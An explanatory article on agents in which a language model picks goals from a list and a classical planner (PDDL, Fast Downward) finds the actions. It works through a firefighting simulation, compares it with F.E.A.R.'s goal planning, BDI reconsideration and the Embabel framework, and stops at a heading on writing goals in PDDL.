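# Agents in which a language model chooses the goal and a classical planner finds the actions

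## What are a planning task, a plan and an infeasible action?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will take an agent from its present situation to a goal. An agent here is any program that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it, such as a character in a video game or the control software of a robot. A classical planner takes a formal description of the world and searches by trying out actions on that description. It returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, or reports that none exists.

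Some researchers now pair such planners with language models. The language model reads a description of a situation in ordinary language and chooses a goal, and the planner finds the actions to reach it. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025) built a game character this way for a firefighting simulation. They explain the planning half with a simplified scene, small enough to work through completely, that has one firefighter, one burning car and one extinguisher.

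A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Repeatedly adding the prediction to the text and running the model again produces longer passages. Nothing in this process checks the output against the world. If an agent prompts its model with a description of a burning car and the question of what a firefighter should do, a likely answer is "put out the fire". That is sensible advice, but the firefighter can't follow it yet if the extinguisher is at the other end of the street. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir class infeasible answers like this as hallucinations, together with incoherent ones. A model can also name an object that isn't there, or propose a goal that no available action could achieve. Telling these mistakes apart requires a more precise definition of an action.

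### States, actions and plans

In classical planning a state is a set of facts, such as "the firefighter is at L1". Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives the usual definition of a planning task as a tuple of four parts:

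P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩

F is the set of all facts that could hold, A is the set of actions, I ⊆ F is the initial state, and G ⊆ F contains the facts that the goal requires. An action a is applicable in a state s exactly when PRE(a) ⊆ s, that is, when every precondition is among the current facts. Taking it produces a new state:

γ(s, a) = (s ∖ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

Applying an action removes from the state the facts that the action deletes, inserts the ones it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. The function γ is the transition function. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines it as a partial function, meaning that it has no value where the action isn't applicable. If an action's preconditions fail, there is no next state, not even a bad or unchanged one, so whatever was meant to come next has no state to start from.

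A plan is a finite sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It is executable if a₁ is applicable in the initial state, a₂ is applicable in the state that a₁ produces, and so on to the end. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. A task with no valid plan is unsolvable. *Planning Task Shielding* reserves the word "plan" for sequences that reach the goal, whereas Ghallab and colleagues call any sequence of actions a plan and the successful ones solutions. The looser usage is more convenient for discussing language models, whose plans may not work.

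The tuple's set of required facts can't express a goal such as "the car is not burning", which requires a fact to be false. Ghallab and colleagues instead define the goal as a set of goal states, and *GenePlan* (2026) does the same. A plan is then valid if it ends in any of these states. For the burning car, the goal states are all the states that lack the fact "the car is burning".

### The domain file and the problem file

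The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) uses templates so that people don't have to write out every fact and action by hand. Researchers published it in 1998 for a planning competition, and it is still the standard notation.

PDDL divides a task into two files. The domain file holds what stays the same across tasks: the types of object, the kinds of fact, and the actions, with variables in place of particular objects. The problem file gives one task's objects, initial state and goal. A firefighting simulation therefore needs one domain file and a new problem file for each scene.

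In the domain file of Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir there are locations and items, and an item is either a car or an extinguisher. Four kinds of fact cover everything: an item is in a location, the firefighter is in a location, the firefighter has an item, and an item is burning. The firefighter can go from one place to another, take an extinguisher, and put out a fire. The paper spells out only the second of these actions and describes the others as analogous. In the same style, going somewhere would look like this:

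```
(:action goFromTo
  :parameters (?from ?to - Location)
  :precondition (FirefighterIn ?from)
  :effect (and (not (FirefighterIn ?from))
               (FirefighterIn ?to)))
```

Before or during the search, a planner replaces the variables with objects of the right type. This is called grounding, and it can make the number of actions grow fast. Ghallab and colleagues point out that a template with p variables, each of which can take v values, yields v^p actions. With ten locations, a template for moving from one location to another therefore yields a hundred actions.

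Grounding also rules out actions on made-up objects. If the problem file lists no hose, the task contains no action "take the hose". It contains no action "take the car" either, because the template for taking accepts only objects of type extinguisher.

### The extinguisher example, step by step

The firefighter and the burning car c1 are at L1, and the extinguisher e1 is at L2. The goal is that c1 is not burning. The three actions have the following preconditions and effects.

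| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | firefighter at x | firefighter at y | firefighter at x |
| Take extinguisher e at x | e at x; firefighter at x | firefighter has e | e at x |
| Put out fire on car c at x | firefighter has an extinguisher; firefighter at x; c at x; c burning | nothing | c burning |

The last row involves some reconstruction. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir do state, for the full version of the scene, that putting out a fire requires carrying an extinguisher. That the firefighter must also stand next to the car is an inference from the plan their planner found, since the plan has the firefighter walk back to L1 before tackling the fire. The plan has four steps, and the facts change like this:

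| After | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| Start | firefighter at L1; car at L1; extinguisher at L2; car burning |
| 1. Go from L1 to L2 | firefighter at L2; car at L1; extinguisher at L2; car burning |
| 2. Take the extinguisher | firefighter at L2; car at L1; firefighter has extinguisher; car burning |
| 3. Go from L2 to L1 | firefighter at L1; car at L1; firefighter has extinguisher; car burning |
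| 4. Put out the fire | firefighter at L1; car at L1; firefighter has extinguisher |

Each step before the last makes a later one possible. Going to L2 makes "firefighter at L2" true, which is required for taking the extinguisher. Taking the extinguisher makes true the fact that step 4 requires. Step 4 removes the fact "car burning", so the final state is a goal state and the plan is valid.

Now suppose that the agent starts with "put out the fire". Three of the four preconditions hold: the firefighter is at L1, the car is at L1, and the car is burning. The fourth, that the firefighter has an extinguisher, does not hold in the initial state. So the action isn't applicable, γ gives no next state, and every plan that begins with this action fails at its first step. This is an infeasible action in the strict sense. Three steps later, the same action is the right one. Whether an action is feasible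 depends on the current state, which is one reason why a model with only a general idea of what firefighters do can get it wrong.

Small changes to the plan make it fail in other ways. "Go to L2, take the extinguisher" is executable but not valid, because the car is still burning at the end. In "Go to L2, go to L1, put out the fire", the first two actions work but the third is infeasible, because the firefighter has no extinguisher. If the problem file contained no extinguisher, the firefighter could only walk between L1 and L2. The goal would still sound reasonable in English, but the task would be unsolvable because of the goal rather than any one action.

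### How a planner finds the plan

The most direct method is forward search. The planner starts from the initial state, lists the applicable actions, computes the state each one leads to, and repeats this from those states until it reaches a goal state. To avoid loops, it discards any state it has already passed through on the way.

The firefighter scene requires very little search. At the start, the only useful move is to go to L2, since the firefighter can't take an extinguisher from a distance or put out a fire without one. At L2, the firefighter can take the extinguisher or walk back, but walking back only recreates the initial state. The search continues in this way to the four-step plan. With two items and two locations, there are ten possible facts and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of facts, but the three actions can reach only six of these sets from the start. Most of the others make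 no sense, such as those in which the firefighter is in two places at once. Ghallab and colleagues note that nobody has to forbid such states explicitly, because no plan reaches one if the initial state and the actions make sense.

For larger tasks, the search needs guidance from a heuristic function, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate and keeps the others in memory in case the current path reaches a dead end. Fast Downward, the planner in the firefighter agent, searches in a similar way. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) divides the planner's operation into three phases.

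In its first phase, Fast Downward translates the PDDL files into a more compact form by grouping together facts that exclude one another. For example, "firefighter at L1" and "firefighter at L2" become one variable with two possible values. The whole scene then needs only three such variables (where the firefighter stands, whether the extinguisher is on the ground or in hand, and whether the car burns), which allow eight combinations instead of 1,024. The second phase builds the data structures for the search, including a fast way to look up the applicable actions in any state and a graph of which variables depend on which. Here the fire depends on the extinguisher and on the firefighter's position, and the extinguisher depends on the firefighter's position. The third phase is the search. To estimate the distance to the goal, Fast Downward starts at the goal and works down the dependency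 graph until only simple path-finding problems remain, hence the "Downward" in its name.

Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a planner's answers. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) calls an algorithm sound if every plan it returns is certain to reach the goal, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness is easy to achieve in forward search, because the planner adds only applicable actions and stops only at a goal state. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* makes explicit that a sound planner's plan works in any situation that satisfies the initial conditions given to the planner. If the firefighter is not at the location given in those conditions, the plan may fail.

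Completeness depends more on the details of the search. Breadth-first search, which tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans and so on, finds a plan for every solvable classical task. A greedy search that follows a single path and never backtracks can miss one. Even a complete planner may take impractically long, because deciding whether a grounded task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, and no fast general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. This result describes the worst case, and Ghallab and colleagues stress that many planning domains are far easier and that good heuristics often lead to a plan very quickly.

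### What classical planning assumes

Classical planning assumes a heavily simplified world. The planner knows the current state completely, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so no one else acts, and fires neither spread nor burn out while the firefighter is walking. Time is also left out, so actions have no duration and never overlap.

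Few real environments, if any, meet all these conditions, as Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the simplification because classical models are much easier to build and use than richer ones, and the errors may be tolerable if they are rare and do little harm. The actions are simplified too. "Open the door" is one step for a planner, but a robot has to move to the door, grasp the knob, turn it and pull, and any of these can go wrong.

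Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists typical problems for a service robot: the gripper slips off the doorknob, the door is locked, or a navigation error takes the robot into the wrong room. Other people can also interfere by loading something onto the robot that gets in the way, or by handing it the object it was going to fetch. Simulations have fewer mechanical accidents, but unexpected changes still happen in them. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir ran some of their firefighting scenes with as many as four characters acting at once, which breaks the assumption that only the agent changes the world. A second firefighter could take the extinguisher while the first is on the way to L2.

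The usual remedy is a simple execution program that checks the actual state before each step and stops if the next action is no longer applicable. The agent can then call the planner again from the current state. Ghallab and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Replanning before every action takes more computing time, but it lets the agent benefit from lucky changes, such as a colleague having carried the extinguisher to the car. Replanning only when a simulation of the remaining steps fails usually takes less, but the agent would probably still walk to L2 when it no longer needed to, as long as the old plan still looked workable.

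## How does the agent get from a situation to a goal and from a goal to actions?

In the extinguisher example, the problem file fixed the goal before the search began. An agent that has to handle unforeseen situations needs a way to choose its own goal, and Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir leave this choice to the language model. They built their agent for Rhymas, a simulation framework for emergency training under development with Catalonia's school for firefighters. Trainees need other characters around them, such as bystanders and paramedics, and the training requires fewer staff if nobody has to control each character by hand. These characters should behave plausibly, but they don't have to be optimal.

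The full test scene adds a person, Peter, inside the burning car. An extinguisher stands nearby, and a green square on the ground marks a safe zone. A character can walk somewhere, pick up an object or a person, drop what it is carrying, and put out a fire if it is carrying the extinguisher.

### The parts of the agent

The Reasoner is the module that prompts the language model. It stores a list of sentences about what the character has perceived, such as "There is a fire called Fire1", which Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir call memories. It also stores a short personality text with the character's name, role and duty, which for one firefighter includes "My duty is to put out fires and, above all, to save people." A user has to write only this personality text for each new character. When it is time to choose a goal, the Reasoner combines the personality text, the memories, the character's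 current action and a list of possible goals into one prompt, and the language model picks a goal from the list.

The Planner represents the same situation formally, as the objects in the scene, the facts about them and the current goal. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir keep the planning problem in memory with a Python library called Unified Planning, because writing new PDDL files to disk after every change would be slow and awkward. The library passes the problem to Fast Downward and returns the plan as a list of actions, which replaces the previous plan.

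The Interface connects these two modules to the simulation. Rhymas describes the world as a collection of entities and relations between pairs of them, such as the burning relation between a fire and a car. The Interface translates this description into sentences for the Reasoner and into objects and facts for the Planner. It also runs the agent's main loop and sends the planned actions to the simulation one at a time. The two translations have to agree. If a faulty sentence template left out that Peter was inside the car, the model would choose a goal for a different situation from the one given to the Planner.

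A separate module contains the domain definition, the counterpart of the PDDL domain file. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir wrote it by hand, because a description of the current world usually doesn't reveal what an action requires or changes. They list generating it automatically as future work.

The General Goals module connects the model's choice to the planner. It contains five kinds of goal: doing nothing, saving someone, putting out a fire, healing someone and calling the firefighters. For each kind, a programmer supplies a test of whether the goal makes sense for a given object, a phrase for the language model, and one or more predicates (formal facts) that the planner has to make true. Applied to the objects in the scene, these produce specific goals:

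| Kind of goal | Condition | Phrase for the model | Goal for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save someone | Peter is in danger | "Take Peter out of the fire" | Peter is inside the safe zone |
| Heal someone | Peter is a person and is injured | "Heal Peter" | Peter is healed |
| Put out a fire | Fire1 exists | "Put out Fire1" | the car is not burning |

The planner's goal in the last row comes from the simplified scene, and the goals in the other two rows come from the full agent. Each phrase is paired with its predicate, so the model's choice of phrase determines the planner's goal without further interpretation. Unlike a model that writes its own goals, this model never writes a predicate, so it can't get the notation wrong or refer to a fact that the domain doesn't contain.

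The programmer must make each phrase match its predicate, and the match may not be exact. Pulling Peter from the car and setting him down beside it would take him out of the fire but not into the safe zone. The planner works from the predicate, so its plan carries him to the safe zone, and the difference does no harm in this case. A less careful pairing could make the character do something other than what the model chose, and nothing in the agent would detect it.

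A developer who wants to use the agent in a new environment can keep the Reasoner and the Planner unchanged but has to write a new Interface, domain definition and set of goals. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir name a more general Interface as an important next step.

### The five-step loop

Rhymas calls the agent at every iteration of the simulation, and the agent goes through the same five steps each time:

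1. The Interface receives the new world state and lists the goals that are possible in it.
2. It translates the world state into sentences and facts, adds any new sentences to the memories, and brings the planning problem up to date.
3. If there is a new memory, the language model chooses a goal again.
4. If the planning problem or the goal has changed, the planner makes a new plan.
5. If the plan has changed or the character has finished its last action, the Interface takes the next action off the plan and sends it to the simulation.

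Most iterations require little computation. For example, the agent calls neither the model nor the planner while a firefighter walks across an otherwise unchanging scene. A changed plan can interrupt an action, because step 5 doesn't wait for the character to finish it.

Steps 3 and 4 have separate triggers, so in principle the planner can plan again without the model choosing a goal again. This is useful when, for example, a blocked path may only require a new route to the same goal. The design allows for this because the Interface is supposed to add only relevant changes to the memories. However, the implementation tries to add every entity and every relation to both the memories and the planning problem, so a change that makes the planner plan again will usually make the model choose a goal again too.

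Those changes include the results of the character's own actions. Once a firefighter has lifted Peter out of the car, the fact that Peter is no longer inside counts as a new memory. Read literally, the rules make the model reconsider after many of the steps that go to plan. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir don't report how many model calls a scene takes.

The planner receives only the current state, while the language model receives a running history and has to infer the current state from it. When a fire goes out, the Interface deletes it from the planning problem but adds a sentence to the memories stating that the fire's existence "is no longer true". The history stays short with one car and one fire, but in a long exercise the prompt would fill up with outdated statements, which a small model might misread.

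### One cycle with Peter in the car

Suppose a firefighter arrives whose personality text prioritizes people over fires. The world state contains the car, the fire, Peter, the extinguisher and the safe zone. It also contains two relations, that Peter is inside the car and that the fire is burning the car. The General Goals module checks which goals apply. Saving Peter applies because he is in danger, and putting out the fire also applies. Healing him does not apply as long as he is uninjured. Doing nothing and calling the firefighters may also apply, but the rest of this example leaves them out.

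Everything is new in this first iteration, so the model has to choose. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir print a very similar prompt for a simplified scene, in which a firefighter named Marc perceives a fire, a person, and the fact that the person is inside the fire. The prompt lists two options, saving the person or putting out the fire, and the model has to give the number of its choice. It replies with a short paragraph that begins with a firefighter's duty to save lives and ends by choosing option 1, to save the person.

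The reply mentions a "burning building", although the prompt contains no building. A small hallucination like this might lead an agent to look for a door, but it has no effect here because the agent uses only the option number. The program has to find that number in a paragraph of prose, which is a minor weakness.

Option 1 corresponds to the predicate that Peter is inside the safe zone, and this becomes the planner's goal. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir print no plan for it, but the available actions suggest an obvious one:

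1. Go to the car.
2. Pick up Peter.
3. Go to the safe zone.
4. Drop Peter.

The extinguisher isn't in the plan because the goal can be achieved while the car is still burning. If the domain definition didn't allow anyone to lift a person out of a burning car, the same goal would produce a longer plan in which the firefighter first fetches the extinguisher and puts out the fire. An observer might then conclude that the firefighter cares more about fires than people, even though the model had chosen to save Peter. The character's apparent priorities therefore come partly from the model and partly from the hand-written preconditions.

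The Interface sends the first action, "go to the car", and the firefighter starts walking. Suppose a paramedic reaches Peter first and carries him to the safe zone. At the next iteration, Peter is no longer in danger, so saving him disappears from the list of goals. The memories now include two new facts, that Peter has left the car and that he is in the safe zone, so the model chooses again and picks "Put out Fire1". Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir observed this in their tests, where the firefighter who puts people first went to extinguish the fire when nobody was in danger.

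The goal and the planning problem have both changed, so the planner makes a new plan to fetch the extinguisher, return to the car and put out the fire. The Interface sends the first action of this plan immediately, and the firefighter turns towards the extinguisher without finishing the walk to the car. This new behaviour comes from a changed list of goals, another choice by the model and another search by the planner, not from a rule that a programmer wrote for a paramedic getting there first.

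### What the test found

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir first tried online services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the replies were slow and the free versions limited the number of prompts. They then ran a model on their own computer, whose graphics card had 8 GB of memory and could hold only small models. After trying several, they settled on Mistral, which they specify in their shorter 2024 paper as the 7-billion-parameter version. Mistral replied in about 0.5 seconds, while Fast Downward found its plans almost instantly. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero.

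When the simulation's graphics and the model shared one computer's graphics card, a single iteration took tens of seconds or even minutes, so the two researchers moved the graphics to a second computer.

They tested five characters: Peter, a bystander outside the car, a firefighter who puts people first, a firefighter who puts fires first, and a paramedic. Of the nine scenarios, five had a single character, three had a pair (the two firefighters, the people-first firefighter with the paramedic, and the people-first firefighter with Peter), and one had every character except the bystander.

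Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir found the behaviour plausible and coherent throughout. The characters tried to rescue Peter or help however they could, and a bystander acting alone called the firefighters. The personality texts clearly affected the choices but did not fully control them. The firefighter told to put people first always did so, while the one told to put fires first usually chose to fight the fire but occasionally saved Peter instead.

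The bystander and the paramedic also tended to put the rescue first, despite their instructions. To keep the bystander out of danger, Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir had to write an unusually strict text. It begins "My duty is to prioritize safety above all" and rules out any risky action if someone better qualified is present. They attribute the problem to the model's training, which gives it a kind of common sense that conflicts with the prompt. This explanation is reasonable, since most writing about burning cars probably favours getting the person out.

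At temperature zero, the same prompt should produce almost the same reply every time. The fire-first firefighter's lapses therefore probably came from differences between prompts, such as another character's presence, an extra memory or a different current action. If so, some situations would reliably produce the wrong choice. The designer would have to find those situations, because the lapses wouldn't occur at a fixed rate that repeated sampling could average out.

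The planner doesn't help with this problem because saving Peter and putting out the fire are both achievable, and it returns a valid plan for whichever goal it receives.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir give no success rates and don't state how often they ran each scenario, so "most of the time" could mean six runs out of ten or nineteen out of twenty. They also didn't run the same scenes with a behaviour tree, or with the same model choosing every action itself, for comparison. The test is best read as a demonstration that the parts work together in a small scene and that a few sentences of personality text can change what a character does. It doesn't establish how reliable the agent is or whether it is better than a simpler design. The model was small even at the time, and Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir suggest that a larger one might follow its personality text more faithfully.

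### F.E.A.R. and goals with numeric priorities

Video games used planners in this way long before language models were available. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how each enemy character in the 2005 shooter F.E.A.R. had a set of goals with numeric priorities and used a planner to pursue the one with the highest priority. In one of the paper's diagrams, working at a desk has priority 8, being stunned 80 and dying 100.

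Orkin and his colleagues called their planning method Goal-Oriented Action Planning (GOAP). It is a simple form of classical planning with a cost added to each action, and the planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A plain attack cost 5 and most other actions cost 1, so a soldier who could take cover and fire from there, at a total cost of 2, did that instead of shooting in the open.

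Separating goals from actions made it easy to vary the characters. Orkin gives a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier patrols and shoots when he sees the player, while the assassin clings to a wall and then jumps down to attack with his fists. The rat cannot attack, so the planner finds no plan for killing the enemy, the higher-priority goal, and the rat keeps patrolling. The firefighter agent's published loop relies on the General Goals module to offer only achievable goals and has no such fallback if the chosen goal turns out to have no plan.

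The triggers are very similar in the two agents. Orkin explains in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* that a character re-evaluates its goals when its sensors detect a significant change, and plans again when the most relevant goal changes. In one example, the player slams an office door and blocks it. The character kicks the door, fails to open it and records that it is impassable. It then plans again, finds another route, runs round the office and dives in through a window.

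Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir replace the numbers with a language model. The designer no longer has to rank every goal in advance on one scale, and can write a sentence such as the bystander's, where the right choice depends on who else is present. But the agent becomes less predictable. If putting out fires has priority 90 and saving people 80, the firefighter will always go for the fire, whereas the language model sometimes chooses differently. Calling the model is also slower than comparing a few numbers, which takes almost no time. A half-second call lasts thirty frames in a game running at sixty frames per second, and Orkin required even the planner to finish within one frame.

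### How often should the agent reconsider?

An agent that never reconsiders will keep walking towards a car that Peter has already left, but one that reconsiders all the time may never achieve its goal. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, describes a BDI agent as one that holds beliefs about its environment, has desires or goals, commits to some of them as intentions, and carries out plans to achieve them. In most of these agents, the plans come from a library that developers write in advance. Ciatto and colleagues have a language model write new plans for the library, whereas in the firefighter agent the language model chooses the goal and a planner finds the actions.

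The firefighter agent fits this scheme fairly well. Its beliefs are its memories and planning problem, its desires are in the list of possible goals, and its intention is the chosen goal with its plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to modern language-model agents and includes a reconsideration policy. This policy sets how often and on what signals an agent plans again, which means balancing stability against responsiveness. The firefighter agent reconsiders its goal whenever it gets a new memory.

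The BDI literature calls an agent bold if it finishes its current plan before reconsidering, and cautious if it reconsiders at every opportunity. An ideal agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its mind. No agent can know when that is without deliberating, so a practical one needs a test that takes less computation. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, traces this idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman and his colleagues. In their design, an agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless a quick check finds one worth deliberating about. Cariani stresses that the check must take less computation than the deliberation it is meant to save, and that it will therefore sometimes be wrong. He also distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it, since an agent can reconsider and keep its plan. The firefighter agent reconsiders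 without revising whenever the model returns the same goal as before.

By this standard, checking for new memories does well on computation, because the program only has to compare lists, but it predicts poorly whether the goal should change. It responds the same way when a colleague rescues Peter as when the firefighter picks up the extinguisher as planned. In busy scenes, the agent is therefore close to the cautious end of the scale. With four characters present, one event can trigger four model calls, which would take about two seconds if they ran one after another.

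Experiments with other language-model agents give some idea of the costs. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should make a new plan only when the expected gain over the old plan exceeds the cost, which has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

These stand for the computation, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model in a survival game and in a search through a partly hidden network, a hundred times each, and varied how often it wrote a plan. It did best at intermediate frequencies in both. In the network task, it retraced its steps most when it planned before every action. Instructions to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because the models tended to plan either always or never. This is one reason to have ordinary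 code decide when to call the model, as the firefighter agent does.

*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions. Success fell by about 15% when the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. Its routes were also longer, averaging 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two steps and fewer when it updated every step. However, the agent had learned its task while updating at every step, so the comparison favoured that frequency. The best frequency probably depends on the task and on how good the new plans are.

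In both studies, a language model wrote the plans. In Paglieri and colleagues' formula for instability, frequent planning does more damage when the plans are poor. Fast Downward returns a valid plan whenever one exists, so planning again for an unchanged goal should do little harm and takes almost no computation. Choosing the goal again is riskier, because each call is another chance for the model to depart from the character's instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that it did so in 5% of calls and that the calls were independent. Over ten calls, the chance of at least one departure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real calls are not independent, and the prompt's mention of the current action may make departures less likely. Still, this suggests that the agent should replan freely but reconsider its goal sparingly, whereas the implementation tends to do both on the same occasions.

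Long plans carry a further risk if the agent can't see everything. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that plan only from what they have observed with agents that fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. Both kinds solved similar numbers of tasks. In a navigation task, the agents that made assumptions failed many more attempts, but needed around 40% fewer model calls when they had good statistics about the hidden facts. The difference in behaviour mostly disappeared when everything was visible. The firefighter agent receives the whole world state from Rhymas, so it can commit to a complete plan without guessing. Its plans go wrong when the scene changes, often because of another character.

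*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective trigger for such cases. Its agent plays cooperative cooking games and estimates what its partner is currently doing. The agent interrupts its own task only when the partner's actions contradict a stable and confident estimate, and not again until a short waiting period has passed. Simpler triggers, such as replanning at fixed intervals or after certain events, could achieve a similar reward, but only with more than a hundred replans per episode, at least ten times as many as this agent needed. In the car fire, a firefighter using this rule would think again when the paramedic heads for Peter, before Peter reaches the safe zone, but would carry on undisturbed while everyone did what the firefighter expected.

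This work has not produced a general rule for how long an agent should act before replanning, and *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, treats the question as open. The survey recommends measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and computation used as well as success. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir report only the half-second reply time.

Their agent's General Goals module could provide a better filter. It lists the possible goals at every iteration without using the language model, so the Interface could call the model only when that list changes. It would then call the model when Peter arrives in the safe zone, but not when the firefighter picks up the extinguisher. But the filter would sometimes fail, as we would expect from Cariani's argument. Suppose the bystander has decided to rescue Peter and a firefighter then arrives. The list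 may stay the same, because the fire is still burning and Peter is still in danger. If so, the Interface wouldn't call the model, and the bystander's instructions to leave dangerous work to someone better qualified wouldn't be applied.

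## Should the model pick a goal from a list or write one itself?

The firefighter agent's model chooses from a list of goals that ordinary code prepares, so the agent can't pursue any goal that its programmers left out. If the model wrote the planner's goal itself, the agent could respond to far more situations, but the model might write a goal that means something nobody wanted.

Choosing a goal and writing it down are separate skills. Goal selection means deciding which of several possible goals to pursue now, as when the model puts rescuing Peter ahead of putting out the fire. Goal translation means turning a goal stated in ordinary language into the planner's notation. A simulated firefighter mainly needs selection because nobody tells it what to do, while a program that tests video games from written instructions mainly needs translation because a tester has already chosen the goal.

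Goal selection is part of a research field called goal reasoning, which studies agents that can change their own goals. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) treat selection as one of several separate operations in managing goals. They argue that an autonomous system shouldn't have to wait for a person to give it a new goal when something goes wrong.

The agents and frameworks below connect the model to the planner in three ways:

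| Interface | What the model returns | Typical mistake | New situations it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list of goals | One number | A poor choice among sensible goals | New objects, for known kinds of goal |
| Ranking of declared goals | A score for each goal | A goal that only resembles the request | New wording and new sequences of actions |
| Goal written in PDDL | A formal condition | A well-formed condition with the wrong meaning | Any condition that the domain's facts can express |

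### A numbered list

Since the model returns only a number, its main possible mistake is a poor choice, such as the fire-first firefighter's occasional rescue of Peter.

The list adapts somewhat to the scene. If a second car catches fire, the General Goals module adds "Put out Fire2" without any new code. But with twenty people and ten fires, the five kinds of goal could produce up to 52 options: twenty rescues, twenty treatments, ten fires to put out, doing nothing and calling the firefighters. A developer would probably want to shorten such a list before giving it to a small model.

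If a gas bottle is standing next to the burning car, the sensible goal might be to move the bottle. Characters can already pick up objects and drop them elsewhere, so the planner could find a plan. But this goal isn't on the list, and even if the model recommends it in its reply, the agent reads only the option number.

Even the simplified scene with one car and one extinguisher allows far more goals than a list would contain. A goal can require each of the scene's ten facts to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Nearly all of them are contradictory or pointless, such as requiring the firefighter to be in two places at once. A list prevents the model from choosing these, but it also excludes any useful goals that the programmer forgot.

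### Ranking declared goals in Embabel

Embabel, a framework for building language-model agents in Java and Kotlin, reached version 1.0 in 2026. Its co-creator Rod Johnson also created Spring, a widely used Java framework. InfoQ's *Embabel Agent Framework Reaches 1.0* contrasts Embabel with LangGraph, in which developers connect the steps of a workflow in advance. In Embabel, they declare goals and actions, and a planner works out the order of the actions while the program runs. The planner uses GOAP, the method from F.E.A.R.

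Developers rarely have to write preconditions by hand, because Embabel infers most of them from the types of data that each action takes and returns. Johnson, Hein-Heifetz and colleagues, who wrote the framework's guide, illustrate this with an agent that finds news to match a horoscope. It has four actions:

- Extract a person's name and star sign from the user's message.
- Look up the horoscope for that sign.
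- Search for news stories that fit the horoscope.
- Write an amusing article from the results.

The lookup takes a person and returns a horoscope, so its precondition is that a person object exists and its effect is that a horoscope object exists. The developer marks the last action as achieving a goal and adds a short description of that goal.

Suppose a user types "Lynda is a Scorpio, find news for her". In its open mode, Embabel handles the request as follows:

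1. A language model compares the request with all the available goals and gives each goal a score between 0 and 1.
2. Embabel keeps only goals that score above a cut-off, by default 0.6. If none does, it raises an error, and the developer's program can respond in some other way.
3. An optional approval step accepts or rejects the chosen goal. For example, a developer can require a score above 0.8 or block goals with "dangerous" in their names.
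4. Embabel assembles a temporary agent that can use any action from any agent on the system.
5. The planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

Embabel's *Appendix* describes the last step as an A* search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A* extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. In the horoscope example, the article requires a person, a horoscope and news stories. The stories require the horoscope, and the horoscope requires the person, so only one order works. According to Embabel's *Invoking an Agent*, the agent plans again after every action.

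Embabel also has a closed mode, in which the model chooses an agent instead of a goal. That agent works with only its own goals and actions.

The model never writes a formal goal in either mode, but it can match a request with the wrong one. If a developer has described two goals as "report a fire" and "respond to a fire", the request "deal with the fire on level 2" may lead to a report. The choose-goal command shows the score of every goal without running anything. If the wrong goal scores highest, Embabel's *Shell Commands* recommends revising its description. The quality of the ranking therefore depends partly on how well developers describe the goals.

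The cut-off lets the agent decline a request that fits none of its goals. The firefighter agent has only "doing nothing" for such cases. However, the language model also generates the score, and nothing guarantees that goals with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. A low cut-off lets through goals that nobody asked for, while a high one rejects reasonable requests. Johnson and colleagues set it to 0.8 in a sample configuration for a model running on the developer's own computer. Embabel's documentation on goal selection gives no error rates, so developers have to find a suitable value by testing.

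The declared goals also leave out details. "Save Peter" is a complete goal on the firefighter's list, but an agent built like the horoscope example would choose "save someone" and then have a language model extract the name from the request. If the model extracted the wrong name, the agent could rescue the wrong person even though it had chosen the right goal.

Open mode can satisfy a new request by combining actions in an order that no developer planned, but only if a declared goal describes the requested result. A request to move the gas bottle would fail here too, unless someone had declared a goal for it.

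### Writing the goal in PDDL

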